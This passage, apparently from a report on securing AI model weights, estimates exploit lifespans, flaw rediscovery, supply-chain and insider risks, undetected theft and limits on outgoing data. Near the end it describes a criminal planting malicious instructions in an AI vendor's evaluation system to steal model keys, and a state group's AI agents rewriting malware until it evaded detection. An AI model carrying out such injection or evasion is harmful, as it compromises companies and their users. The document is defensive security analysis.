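An exploit has a 75 percent chance of remaining usable for the two years in the informal reading of SL5. If an attacker holds three exploits, any one of which would be enough, and loses them independently, the chance of losing all three within the two years is about 1.6 percent. A developer therefore cannot count on a well-stocked attacker running out of exploits while a certificate is valid.

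Ablon and Bogart also estimated how much of a collection of exploits becomes public each year if its owner regularly removes those that are already public. The median was 5.76 percent over a year and 0.87 percent over 90 days. If the owner removed none, about 40 percent became public over the full 14 years. The yearly median is well below the loss of about 13.5 percent a year implied by an average life of 6.9 years, but the two calculations used different subsets of the data, and a median gives little weight to a few years with heavy losses. Yearly losses also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, so neither yearly figure is precise.

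The study has a more basic limitation, which its authors acknowledged. As Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out, the study measured how often secret flaws become public, whereas critics of government stockpiling mostly want to know how often other states' agencies find the same flaws in secret. (The VEP is the US government's process for deciding whether to tell vendors about flaws it has found.) Someone assessing the security of model weights needs to know something else again, how many usable flaws remain in the developer's systems, regardless of who knows about them.

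### Why other researchers found more rediscovery

Later that year, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, reported that people rediscover flaws more often than RAND's figures suggest. They collected 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, and counted those that at least two separate parties had reported.

| Software | Flaws in the sample | Reported by at least two parties | Share |
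|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are revised figures. In the first version, Herr and colleagues relied on Chrome's "duplicate" labels, some of which Google's testing system had generated automatically. The correction lowered the rates for both browsers by about three percentage points.

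Most of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the kinds of flaws they included. The Harvard data covered only flaws that someone had reported, and the researchers could count a second report only if it came before the patch. When one bug hunter has just found a flaw, others are likely to be able to find it too, because they use similar tools and follow each other's work. BUSBY's researchers, by contrast, chose flaws for their value in operations and kept them secret. They may also have used different search methods, which would matter because fuzzing and manual analysis often find different flaws.

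Herr and colleagues found the gap striking, even though they accepted that the two studies had asked different questions. Within three months, second reports had come in for 9.5 percent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of the Android flaws, compared with RAND's 0.87 percent within 90 days. They also objected that outsiders could not check RAND's results, because its dataset was small and secret. Their own method probably undercounts rediscoveries, since few people report a flaw that already has a patch.

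RAND's sample more closely matches a state's reserve of zero-days, but the choice of sample matters less for a two-year certificate than the two teams' disagreement might suggest. Even if other people found 21.9 percent of the flaws an attacker held every year, only the attacker would know about 61 percent of them after two years.

Low rediscovery also has two possible explanations. Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, or so well hidden that few people find any. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *Taking Stock*, has argued that they are plentiful. Dan Geer, another security specialist, thought they were scarce enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them up. Each repair sets a well-funded attacker back if Geer is right, but makes very little difference if Schneier is. The rediscovery rate alone is not enough to determine which of them is right,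 or how many flaws are left.

### Estimating the unseen from what turns up only once

Ecologists have the same difficulty when they try to work out how many species live in a rainforest from the insects in their traps. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, proposed borrowing their methods for software testing. The simplest is the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the number of things that the searchers have seen exactly once:

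chance that the next find is new ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the total number of finds, including repeats, and f₁ is the number of flaws found only once. Suppose testers searching a program independently have made 200 finds, and 60 flaws were found only once. The chance that the next find is a new flaw is then about 60/200, or 30 percent.

If any one of the 200 finds had come last, it would have been new to the testers only when no other find was of the same flaw. That is true of 60 of the 200. If the next find comes from the same kind of search, it should have about a 30% chance of being new.

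The 30 percent is the chance that the next find is new, not the share of flaws still undiscovered. Böhme also gives a formula for the number of unseen flaws, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of flaws found exactly twice. If 20 flaws were found twice in this example, the estimate is 3,600/40, or 90 unseen flaws. Those 90 could easily be half of all the flaws in the program and still account for only 30 percent of the next finds, because each is hard to find.

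The best statistical case for certifying software after a search that found nothing wrong comes from treating each path through the program as a species and counting the paths that only one input has followed. If no input has exposed an error, that count divided by the number of inputs tried estimates an upper limit on the chance that the next input will. Böhme tested such estimates on six security-critical programs, with more than eight months of fuzzing in total, and they were reasonably accurate even though the fuzzer adjusted its search as it ran.

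Certifiers would benefit from a number of this kind. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not state how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain, so each tester decided when to stop, based mostly on experience.

But an attacker with enough computers can still expose a vulnerability when the chance of doing so with each input is very low. Böhme gives the example of a client who wants that chance to be at most one in 100 million. In 2018, Google's public fuzzing service was already running about 10 trillion inputs a day across more than 50 projects. An attacker who directed that much computing at a single program could hit a flaw up to 100,000 times a day even if the program met the client's limit.

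The estimate fails altogether when the attacker searches differently from the tester. Suppose the testers in the example use a fuzzer that detects only crashes, and continue until only 2 of their last 1,000 finds are new. They would put the chance that the next find is new at about 0.2 percent. But the program may also contain logical errors that let a user read forbidden files without causing a crash, and the fuzzer could trigger one without detecting it. An attacker who reads the code for such errors might find only flaws that are new to the defenders.

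Böhme limits the guarantee to the kinds of flaw that the tool can recognise and to attackers with similar or weaker tools and resources. The guarantee does not cover RAND's OC5 attackers, who by definition have stronger tools or resources.

### What AI searches found in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Many had been in the code for ten or twenty years, missed by earlier searches. The oldest that Anthropic described was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These ages count from the flaw's introduction, so they are not comparable with RAND's figure of 6.9 years, which counts from its discovery.

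Firefox's developers first searched the browser with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and fixed 22 security flaws as a result. They then used an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed another 271, according to their post quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). For scale, Herr and colleagues had counted 1,119 flaws of all severities in Firefox's long-term releases from 2012 to 2016. A Good–Turing estimate based on the first model's finds could not have reliably predicted what the second would find, because the second was a better searcher.

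Officials must formally approve classified US government systems before anyone may use them. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly secure systems within hours, during tests that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a hearing on 11 June. Citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), he said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

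The official's version is safer to rely on, because finding a flaw is only the first step in a break-in. Finley does not report how many of the flaws were zero-days and how many were known flaws or faulty settings that nobody had fixed. Even so, the tests suggest that formal approval is poor evidence that few flaws remain to be found.

### Is the stock running out?

Defenders can read these results as good news. When a vendor fixes a flaw, every attacker who was holding it in reserve, known or unknown, loses it on updated systems. Models are now finding large numbers of old flaws that survived decades of human searching, the kind a state could expect to keep. RAND's average exploit lifespan of 6.9 years comes from a period when people searched with much weaker tools. If AI cut that average to six months, only about 2 percent of an attacker's exploits would last two years. Vendors can also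 search new code for flaws before releasing it, which gives them a head start.

The same results also suggest that there were far more undiscovered vulnerabilities than anyone had been able to show. The OpenBSD flaw had gone 27 years without a public report, and the first AI search of Firefox missed at least 271 flaws that the next one found. A still better model might find many more. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (Rescorla, 2005) cited an argument that testing large systems soon brings diminishing returns, once the obvious bugs are gone. AI may have pushed that point much further out without eliminating it.

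Attackers can use AI too. More than 100 security experts and executives told the US government in June that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work. This matters because, in the long run, an attacker's stock of exploits is roughly the number it adds each year multiplied by the average time each one lasts.

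| Exploits added each year | Average life | Exploits in stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 years | 69 |
| 10 | 6 months | 5 |
| 100 | 6 months | 50 |

(Only the 6.9 years comes from data; the other inputs are illustrative.)

If AI only shortens the life of exploits, the attacker's stock of them nearly disappears. If it also lets the attacker find ten times as many, the stock ends up only a little smaller than it was. Programmers keep introducing flaws when they change code, so the stock can't stay at zero unless they stop making mistakes or stop making changes. This is one argument for RAND's proposed data centres with fixed software, where repeated searches would at least face a set of flaws that nobody was adding to.

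Each reading is probably right about part of the stock. AI can remove most of the old flaws in heavily searched products such as browsers while leaving plenty in specialised or abandoned software that few defenders examine. A certifier needs to know whether enough flaws remain in one developer's systems for a top-tier attacker to get in, and cannot work this out from the number found so far. A thousand repairs might have removed most of a stock of 1,200 or one percent of a stock of 100,000.

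Better data could narrow this down. Firefox's 271 is a count of distinct flaws, which isn't enough for a Good–Turing estimate. For that, its developers would need to search one version of the browser several times independently and publish how many searches found each flaw. They could then give the same version to a stronger model. If it found almost nothing new, few flaws that such searches can find would remain. If it found hundreds more, the earlier estimate would have been too optimistic. The flaws' ages would also help, because a shift from decades-old flaws to recent ones would suggest that the old flaws were nearly gone and that new code was now the main source.

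All of these measurements concern what defenders can find. To learn about the flaws attackers hold in reserve, researchers need flaws that came from attackers, such as zero-days caught in real attacks, and need to know what share of them defenders' AI searches had already found. Leaks provide a few more such flaws. When a group called the Shadow Brokers published attack tools stolen from the NSA, the leak included five serious vulnerabilities, only one of which had already been caught in use and patched. Herr and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from that 20 percent, since nobody outside the agency knew how much of its stock had leaked.

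An intelligence agency could get a much better answer by having a model search software in which the agency already knows of secret flaws, and counting how many of them the model finds. The US agencies that tested Mythos could do this, but they would have little reason to publish the result, because other states could learn from it how much of the American stock of flaws was still usable.

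## Suppliers and insiders

Even if a developer fixed every flaw in its software, a state could still tamper with a product before a supplier delivered it, or pay an employee to copy the weights. An assessor can scan software and run test attacks against it, but has far fewer ways to examine suppliers and staff.

### Many routes to the same file

RAND sorted its 38 attack vectors into nine categories, of which the first four cover ordinary digital intrusion.

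| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Unpatched software, zero-days |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, cracking passwords |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Flaws or deliberate backdoors in encryption |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings, less protected copies |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning tools |
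| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, side channels |
| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, armed break-ins |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampered equipment or code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extortion, planted recruits |

Suppose that each vector were a complete route to the weights, and that the routes succeeded or failed independently. If route i works with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one works is

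1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the routes together. With 38 routes at 1 percent each, this is 1 − 0.99³⁸, or about 32 percent.

Closing one of these routes completely would lower the total by less than one percentage point. Closing all 15 routes in the first four categories would still leave 21 percent. If the eight supply-chain and human-intelligence routes each had a 5 percent chance, the total would be 34 percent even with the other 30 closed. Excellent network security is therefore weak evidence about a developer's overall security.

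These numbers are only illustrative. RAND's scores are not probabilities, and many of its vectors are only steps in a route to the weights. Real routes are also not independent. If each of the 38 routes had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds could range from 1 percent, if they all succeed or fail together, to 38 percent, if no two can succeed at once. Even an assessor who knew each route's chance would still have to work out how the routes depend on each other. RAND also assumes that some attack vectors are still unknown to security experts, so the list is incomplete.

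When several attack routes share a step, one defence at that step can help against all of them. A limit on how fast data can leave the servers slows every thief who uses that channel, whether they got in through a zero-day, a stolen password or a bribe. This is a good reason to put the strongest defences close to the weights. But somebody has to make, install and maintain those defences, and an attacker who compromises that person or company can weaken the protection on many routes at once.

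### Software from outside

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that many organisations used to manage and monitor their networks. According to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company as early as January 2019. The service hid a backdoor in a genuine version of Orion and began using it against American targets in early 2020. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the tampered update. The attackers then concentrated on a much smaller group, compromising nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, The Washington Times (2021) reported.

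FireEye, a security company that was one of the victims, detected an intrusion into its systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds about the backdoor, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. By then about 22 months had passed since the first break-in, nearly the full two years in the informal reading of SL5. Senator Warner pointed out that the US government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity effort had missed the attack. Customers who installed updates promptly, normally good practice, had installed the backdoor with them.

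In 2024 somebody put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a free data-compression package for Linux systems. Some versions of Linux load part of the package when they run SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Over several weeks, Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and that a debugging tool was reporting odd errors. A failed login that normally took 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced the delay to hidden code that interfered with how SSH checked a user's login key.

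Most of that code was in files that looked like test data. One essential piece was only in the packages that the project released, so a reviewer reading the source code in the public repository would not have seen it. The backdoor also checked for signs that it was being analysed. Freund thought the person who added the code was probably directly involved, and that it was less likely that someone had hacked that person's computer. If he was right, this was both a supply-chain attack and an insider attack, and no AI developer could have vetted the insider.

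Open-source software deserves some credit here, because the public code let Freund investigate, and he found the backdoor before most Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions. But he was not a security researcher and was not inspecting XZ for backdoors, and he might have missed this one if it had run half a second faster.

Supply-chain attacks reached OpenAI twice in the spring of 2026. The first involved Axios, a free library that programs use to exchange data over the web and that developers download more than 100 million times a week. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that in late March, attackers whom experts linked to North Korea took over the account of one of Axios's lead maintainers. Their malicious versions of the library stayed online for three hours, according to CPO Magazine. In that time, an automated process at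 OpenAI downloaded and ran one. The process had access to the certificate that identifies OpenAI's Mac applications as genuine.

OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. It blamed a faulty configuration, which used a version label that could change over time instead of one fixed version and set no minimum age for new packages.

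OpenAI then sped up the introduction of protections that included a minimum age for packages. Before the rollout reached two employees' devices, malware in another library, TanStack, infected them. The attackers stole some credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that they reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, and says the new settings would have prevented the malware from being downloaded.

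According to OpenAI, a simple control would have stopped the second attack, which supports the case for certifying controls. An inspector can check for this control, but only by looking at every device, because two machines lacked it even though the company had already adopted it as policy.

A waiting period also works only if somebody else discovers the malware before the period ends. Customers would have had to wait for months to avoid the SolarWinds backdoor. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) described eight malicious packages that attackers had been publishing since August 2023. Some of these attacks are connected. Amazon linked a single North Korean group to four compromises of open-source software since 2025, according to *Amazon uncovers broad North Korean hacking campaign against open-source software* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Waiting also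 delays urgent repairs unless the developer makes exceptions for them.

### Chips, firmware and data-centre operators

A developer can read open-source code, but it usually cannot read the design of the chips it buys or the source code of their firmware, the software built into a device. GAO notes that attackers can interfere with equipment during manufacture, assembly or distribution. Tampered hardware may look ordinary, like the $180 USB cable RAND mentions, which gives an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND also cites a press report that US spy agencies planned in 2011 to place millions of physical and digital "implants".

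The most thorough way to check a chip is to remove its casing, strip away the layers one by one and compare images of them with the design. This destroys the chip, so the developer has to infer the condition of the chips it will use from those it has destroyed. Suppose a state has tampered with 10 of the 10,000 chips in a delivery. If the developer destroys 100 chosen at random, the chance that they include a tampered one is just under 10 percent. The developer would have to destroy about 670 for an even chance, or 5,000 if the state had tampered with only one chip.

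X-ray imaging can leave a chip intact, but examining a whole modern chip in enough detail is slow. Sampling works much better when tampering affects every chip, because inspecting one is then enough. The inspector still needs a trustworthy design to compare it with. If the attacker altered the design before production, every chip would match the altered design, and the comparison would miss the change.

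Many developers also rely on other companies' data centres. An operator's technicians can physically reach the machines, and its administrators may control the software that runs them. Confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the operator, but it shifts much of the trust to the chip's manufacturer. Attackers can also get in through the operator's software. In *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*, Kovacs (2026) reported that a hacker had used a developer's account to replace a tool from the cloud company OVHcloud with a version that steals secrets. Researchers believe attackers had controlled the account since March.

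### Bribed, coerced and planted staff

RAND's human-intelligence category includes bribing employees, extorting them and getting the attacker's own candidates hired. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also consulted experts, who rated human-intelligence threats to the know-how behind the models as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from OC1 upwards. Model weights are less exposed because people can't pass them on in conversation.

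States have recruited employees of technology companies. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* describes two Twitter employees who gave Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022. In a 2024 indictment announced by the department, prosecutors similarly accused a Google engineer of copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese AI companies.

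An arrest at OpenAI in October 2026 has drawn more attention, but no court has decided the case. On 30 September, staff found a recorder with encrypted contents hidden in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. According to the complaint, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025 put it there, although he had no authority to take part in meetings in that room (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027. OpenAI reported no evidence that he stole source code or customers' data (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

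Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. They said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and that the Saudi government had paid for one-way tickets home for his wife and son. A Saudi military official later rebooked the pair on another flight. The defence replied that the official was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). In November a judge granted bail, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

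Even if prosecutors prove everything in the complaint, they will have shown eavesdropping, not theft of weights. The eavesdropping would still matter for the weights' security, because executives' conversations might reveal who can approve access to the weights or which defences are unfinished.

The case also shows a problem with defining security levels by class of attacker. RAND puts disgruntled employees in OC3, but an employee working for a foreign intelligence service may be part of an OC4 or OC5 operation. Both employees may have the same badge, permissions and work history. An assessor who certifies a system against OC3 insiders has to assume that nobody is giving those insiders money, equipment and instructions.

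Vetting can lower the risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel among the measures for the top levels of their scale. But background checks mostly cover a person's past, and a state can begin to bribe or threaten someone after the check. RAND counts several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, and these agencies vet their staff much more strictly than technology companies do.

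### What testers may not do

To measure these risks directly, an assessor would have to attack people and companies that have not agreed to it. A developer can authorise a red team to break into its own network, but threatening an employee's family to find out whether the employee would hand over a password is a crime even if the developer approves the test.

Testers could offer staff a fake bribe where employment law allows it. But refusing a stranger's money does not show how someone would respond to an intelligence service that has spent a year studying their debts and relatives.

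Suppliers are hard to test because they must consent. Breaking into a company's systems without its permission is illegal in most countries, and a customer cannot give that permission for its supplier. A cloud operator has other customers' data to protect, and a chip manufacturer with thousands of customers has little reason to let each of them attack its factories. Testers also cannot put a backdoor into a public open-source project to see whether anyone notices, because everyone else who uses the project would receive it too. They can test a supplier's product where it runs on the developer's own systems, as researchers from the security start-up Cathedral did when they entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. However, this does not test the supplier's factory, its programmers or the delivery of its product.

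There is a partial way around these limits, which is to skip the forbidden step. The developer gives the red team a real employee's account, or installs a harmless imitation of a tampered update, and the team tries to reach the weights from there. The risk from a recruited employee has two factors:

P(theft through a recruit) = P(the attacker recruits someone) × P(the recruit succeeds)

The exercise provides evidence only about how likely a recruit is to succeed, not how likely the attacker is to recruit someone suitable. If a recruit would succeed 10 percent of the time, the risk is 0.1 percent when the attacker has a 1 percent chance of recruiting someone, and 8 percent when it has an 80 percent chance. An assessor has no good basis for choosing between those recruitment figures for an OC5 operation with years to find one willing or frightened employee.

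A cautious assessor can avoid the choice by setting the first factor to 1. The assessor would then certify that no single employee could take the weights, even one working for a foreign state. This claim is much easier to test, because the assessor can go through the company's roles one at a time and ask what each person could do alone.

### Two people instead of one

Two-person approval is the usual way to make a system resistant to corrupt insiders. An assessor then has to judge whether two people are colluding, rather than whether anyone with access is corrupt. If each of two employees independently has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that both are is 0.01 percent.

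That figure applies to one particular pair. In a larger group, an attacker may be able to use any two people who can approve each other's requests.

| People with access | Chance that at least one is corrupt | Chance that at least two are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |

(The table again assumes a 1 percent chance for each person, and independence.)

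The rule helps a great deal however many people have access, but it helps most when few do, and an inspector can count them. A developer can strengthen the rule by having software choose the approver at random. A corrupt employee with one accomplice among 49 colleagues would then get the accomplice only about once in 49 requests, and an honest approver could report any of the other requests. This depends on approvers reading what they approve. If they approve one request in five out of habit, a corrupt employee needs no accomplice and can keep submitting requests until one is approved.

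Independence is the weakest assumption. The correct calculation is

P(both corrupt) = P(first corrupt) × P(second corrupt, given that the first is)

A state that has recruited one employee will choose the second deliberately, and the first can tell it which colleagues have money troubles or relatives in its territory. If the first approach has a 1 percent chance of working and the second has a 30 percent chance, the chance of recruiting both is 0.3 percent, thirty times what it would be if each had an independent 1 percent chance. If the state can put equal pressure on both from the start, for instance because both have family in its territory, the second person adds very little protection. The two-person rule still forces the attacker to approach another person, who may report it, and that deters a service that wants to remain undetected.

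An administrator who can override the rule also invalidates the calculation. Companies often keep this power for emergencies. If the administrator also has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, the total risk is 1 − (0.9999 × 0.99), or about 1.01 percent, roughly the same as if one person guarded the weights alone. The developer can put the administrator under the same rule. Checking this is far easier than finding out whether somebody has taken a bribe, because an inspector can list every account able to change the approval system and try to use each one on its own.

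The list also has to include outsiders. If the developer bought its approval software, the supplier may be able to change it with an update. So may anyone who has broken into the supplier, as Russia's foreign intelligence service did at SolarWinds. The developer can hold updates back until two of its own engineers have reviewed them, but they might miss a backdoor designed to pass review.

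## Thefts that leave no trace

If a state stole the weights through a supplier or an employee, the developer might never find out. The original keeps working, so customers notice no change, and the thief can use the copy in private. An intruder with enough access can also delete or alter the logs that would show the copying. A developer can therefore honestly report no known thefts even if its weights have been stolen.

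Victims of other crimes usually get more help discovering them. Bank customers complain when money disappears, and ransomware gangs have to contact their victims to get paid. A state that has stolen a model's weights has good reason to stay silent, because it would probably like to use the same route to steal the next model, and a developer that learned of the theft would look for that route and close it.

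An assessor might put the chance that a top-tier attacker stole the weights in the past year at 30 percent, and the chance that the developer would have noticed the theft at 20 percent. By the formula for null results, a year without an alarm lowers the chance of theft to 0.24/0.94, or about 26 percent. The developer would have needed an 88 percent chance of noticing to bring it down to 5 percent.

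Waiting longer doesn't help much. A defector, for instance, may still reveal an old theft, but the technical evidence gets worse as companies delete logs and replace machines. Waiting also gives the attacker more time to try.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins, measures "dwell time", which is how long intruders stay in a network before anyone discovers them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median for its 2025 investigations at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage cases, the median was 122 days.

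In 52 percent of all the investigations, the victim found the first evidence itself. In the rest, it learned of the break-in from outsiders (34 percent) or from the attackers (14 percent), but a state that steals weights is unlikely to tell its victim.

Intrusions that used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM went undiscovered for an average of 393 days. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that espionage groups install such malware on routers and similar network devices, which cannot run the usual security software. The malware runs in the device's memory and often survives restarts and attempts to remove it. Because these devices have little storage, investigators find few traces.

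Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. If one of them discovers an intrusion that began 393 days ago, it has no logs for the first ten months, which probably include the break-in itself. Mandiant also found that skilled intruders clear logs and disguise the changes they make to files. It warns that a company without firm evidence may have to assume the worst about what the intruders stole, and say so publicly. For an AI developer, that would mean assuming they had copied the model weights.

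All of these figures come from discovered intrusions. If victims discover five of nine intrusions, after 10, 50, 122, 200 and 400 days, and never discover the other four, an investigator who sees only those five will correctly report a median of 122 days. The median for all nine is 400 days. The investigator cannot adjust the figure without knowing how many cases are missing.

This bias also makes trends hard to interpret. The median would rise if companies got better at finding old intrusions, but it would also rise if intruders got better at hiding. Mandiant thinks last year's rise probably reflects the number of espionage cases and of cases involving North Koreans working in IT jobs. A company that stops an intruder within minutes may have no reason to call in investigators, which biases the median in the other direction. This second bias is smaller because the intrusions it leaves out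 are short, while undiscovered ones can go on for years.

Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check this, but these experts were in a better position to know than anyone who relies on published cases. Even they knew only of attacks that someone had discovered. RAND concluded that estimates based on detected operations would systematically understate how feasible and frequent advanced attacks are.

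### The key that Microsoft lost

In May and June 2023, hackers known as Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official US investigation, describes the group as affiliated with China. A signing key lets its holder create the digital passes that show a user has logged in. Combined with a flaw in Microsoft's software, this key gave access to almost any account on the company's Exchange Online email service. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

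The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff saw unusual access to its mail on 15 June, and the next day an alert they had written went off. The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid extra. The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft. Ten days later, Microsoft realised somebody was using its key.

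Microsoft then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the thieves had obtained the key, ranging from theft by an insider while Microsoft was creating the key to the use of a quantum computer to break the encryption. Teams tried to establish how the theft had happened, and to show that it could not happen the same way again and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. They found no sign that anyone had broken into the company's identity system.

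In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558* named a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails, as the most probable source of the key that the group Storm-0558 had stolen. Microsoft had found no crash dump that contained the key. It admitted this to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November but did not correct the public account until March 2024. In its report, completed that month, the Board concluded that Microsoft "does not know how or when" the group got the key. The Board also left open whether the group had taken other keys.

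Microsoft created the key in 2016, so the theft could have happened at any time over about seven years. The company suspects that the same group stole the key in a 2021 break-in through an engineer's account, but it gave the Board no specific evidence of a connection. Even the date of the first email theft is uncertain, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

The Board blamed a series of avoidable errors. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in 2021 but did not, and it lacked security controls that other cloud companies had. A more careful developer might do better. But Microsoft knew the key had been stolen, had help from US agencies, and still could not find out how the thieves got it. A developer with no reason to suspect a theft would not even investigate. Microsoft learned of its loss only because the thieves used the key on Microsoft's own service, where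 a customer could see the effects, whereas someone who steals weights never has to touch the developer's systems again.

To prepare for such an investigation, a developer can send logs over a one-way link to a separate network, where an intruder cannot edit them, as in RAND's SL4 benchmark. RAND also suggests placing fake copies of the weights on servers that no employee uses, so that any attempt to open them raises an alarm, though many experts think such traps are ineffective. Protected logs are an improvement, and an inspector can check for them, but they contain only what the system records. If an employee with permission to use the weights copies them during normal work, the log entry may look like hundreds of others.

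### Attackers who are easy to see

Some attackers are much easier to notice. In 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology companies turned to the AI industry. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the criminal planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation system and obtained the passwords and keys stored there, including the vendor's keys to several companies' AI models. The criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, using much the same method each time.

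The criminal was trying to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says the criminal tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed. The stolen keys came from customers' systems, and the criminal never got into Anthropic's own.

This is useful evidence about criminals. An attacker who repeats one method against thirty companies in four days gives defenders many chances to notice, so a failure here is stronger evidence than a year with no known incidents. But we can learn very little from this about an OC5 operation that spends years on one target. Gaining access to a model is also a different goal from stealing its weights.

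Anthropic could follow the attack in unusual detail because the criminal was using Claude to carry it out. It had the same visibility into a Russian espionage group, whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware. If a product detected the malware, the agents rewrote it until it went undetected. The group also turned off read receipts on the WhatsApp accounts it had taken over, so that the owners would not notice someone reading their messages. Anthropic would not have this visibility into an attack by a state that ran its own model or one that anyone can download.

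Rewriting malware also makes it harder to estimate a developer's chance of noticing a theft, because a detection rate measured on known malware will not apply to the rewritten version.

### Measuring what leaves

A signing key is so small that stealing it makes no visible difference to network traffic. Model weights are much larger, which helps the defender. Transferring two terabytes of weights would take about 185 days at 1 megabit per second, but less than two days at 100 megabits per second. A developer that limits and measures all outgoing data might therefore catch a theft in progress, or make it too slow to be worth attempting.

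Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, take this argument furthest. If a limit allows only 10 gigabytes to leave a server, nobody can steal more than that from it over the network, however skilled they are and whether or not anyone notices the theft. An inspector can test the limit by trying to send out a large harmless file.

Developers already use the idea in a weaker form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes limits on outgoing data among the company's safeguards, but only as a way to make theft slower and easier to detect. RAND suggests setting the hardware limit in its SL4 benchmark at, for example, 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a two-terabyte model that is 100 gigabytes a year, so a full copy would take 20 years.

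Customers' answers have to leave the same servers, so a tight limit on outgoing data could cut off users. Rinberg and colleagues propose compressing the answers so that the developer can set a tighter limit without doing so. In their tests, a model first rewrote its answer more briefly, and software then encoded the result using a language model's predictions. Together, the two steps reduced the data to about 3 percent of its original size.

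They also tried a more extreme method. A small model outside the protected system drafts an answer, then improves it by asking the large model yes-or-no questions. Only the large model's replies need to leave the system, at one bit each. On the easier tests, ten replies let the small model solve between 23 and 72 percent of the problems that it had failed but the large model could solve. On harder tests, it solved between 7 and 38 percent. Some of that gain came from the small model revising its own work, since it also improved when it answered the questions itself. A developer could not run its whole service this way, but rewriting alone would allow a limit about thirty times tighter.

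### Smaller copies and other exits

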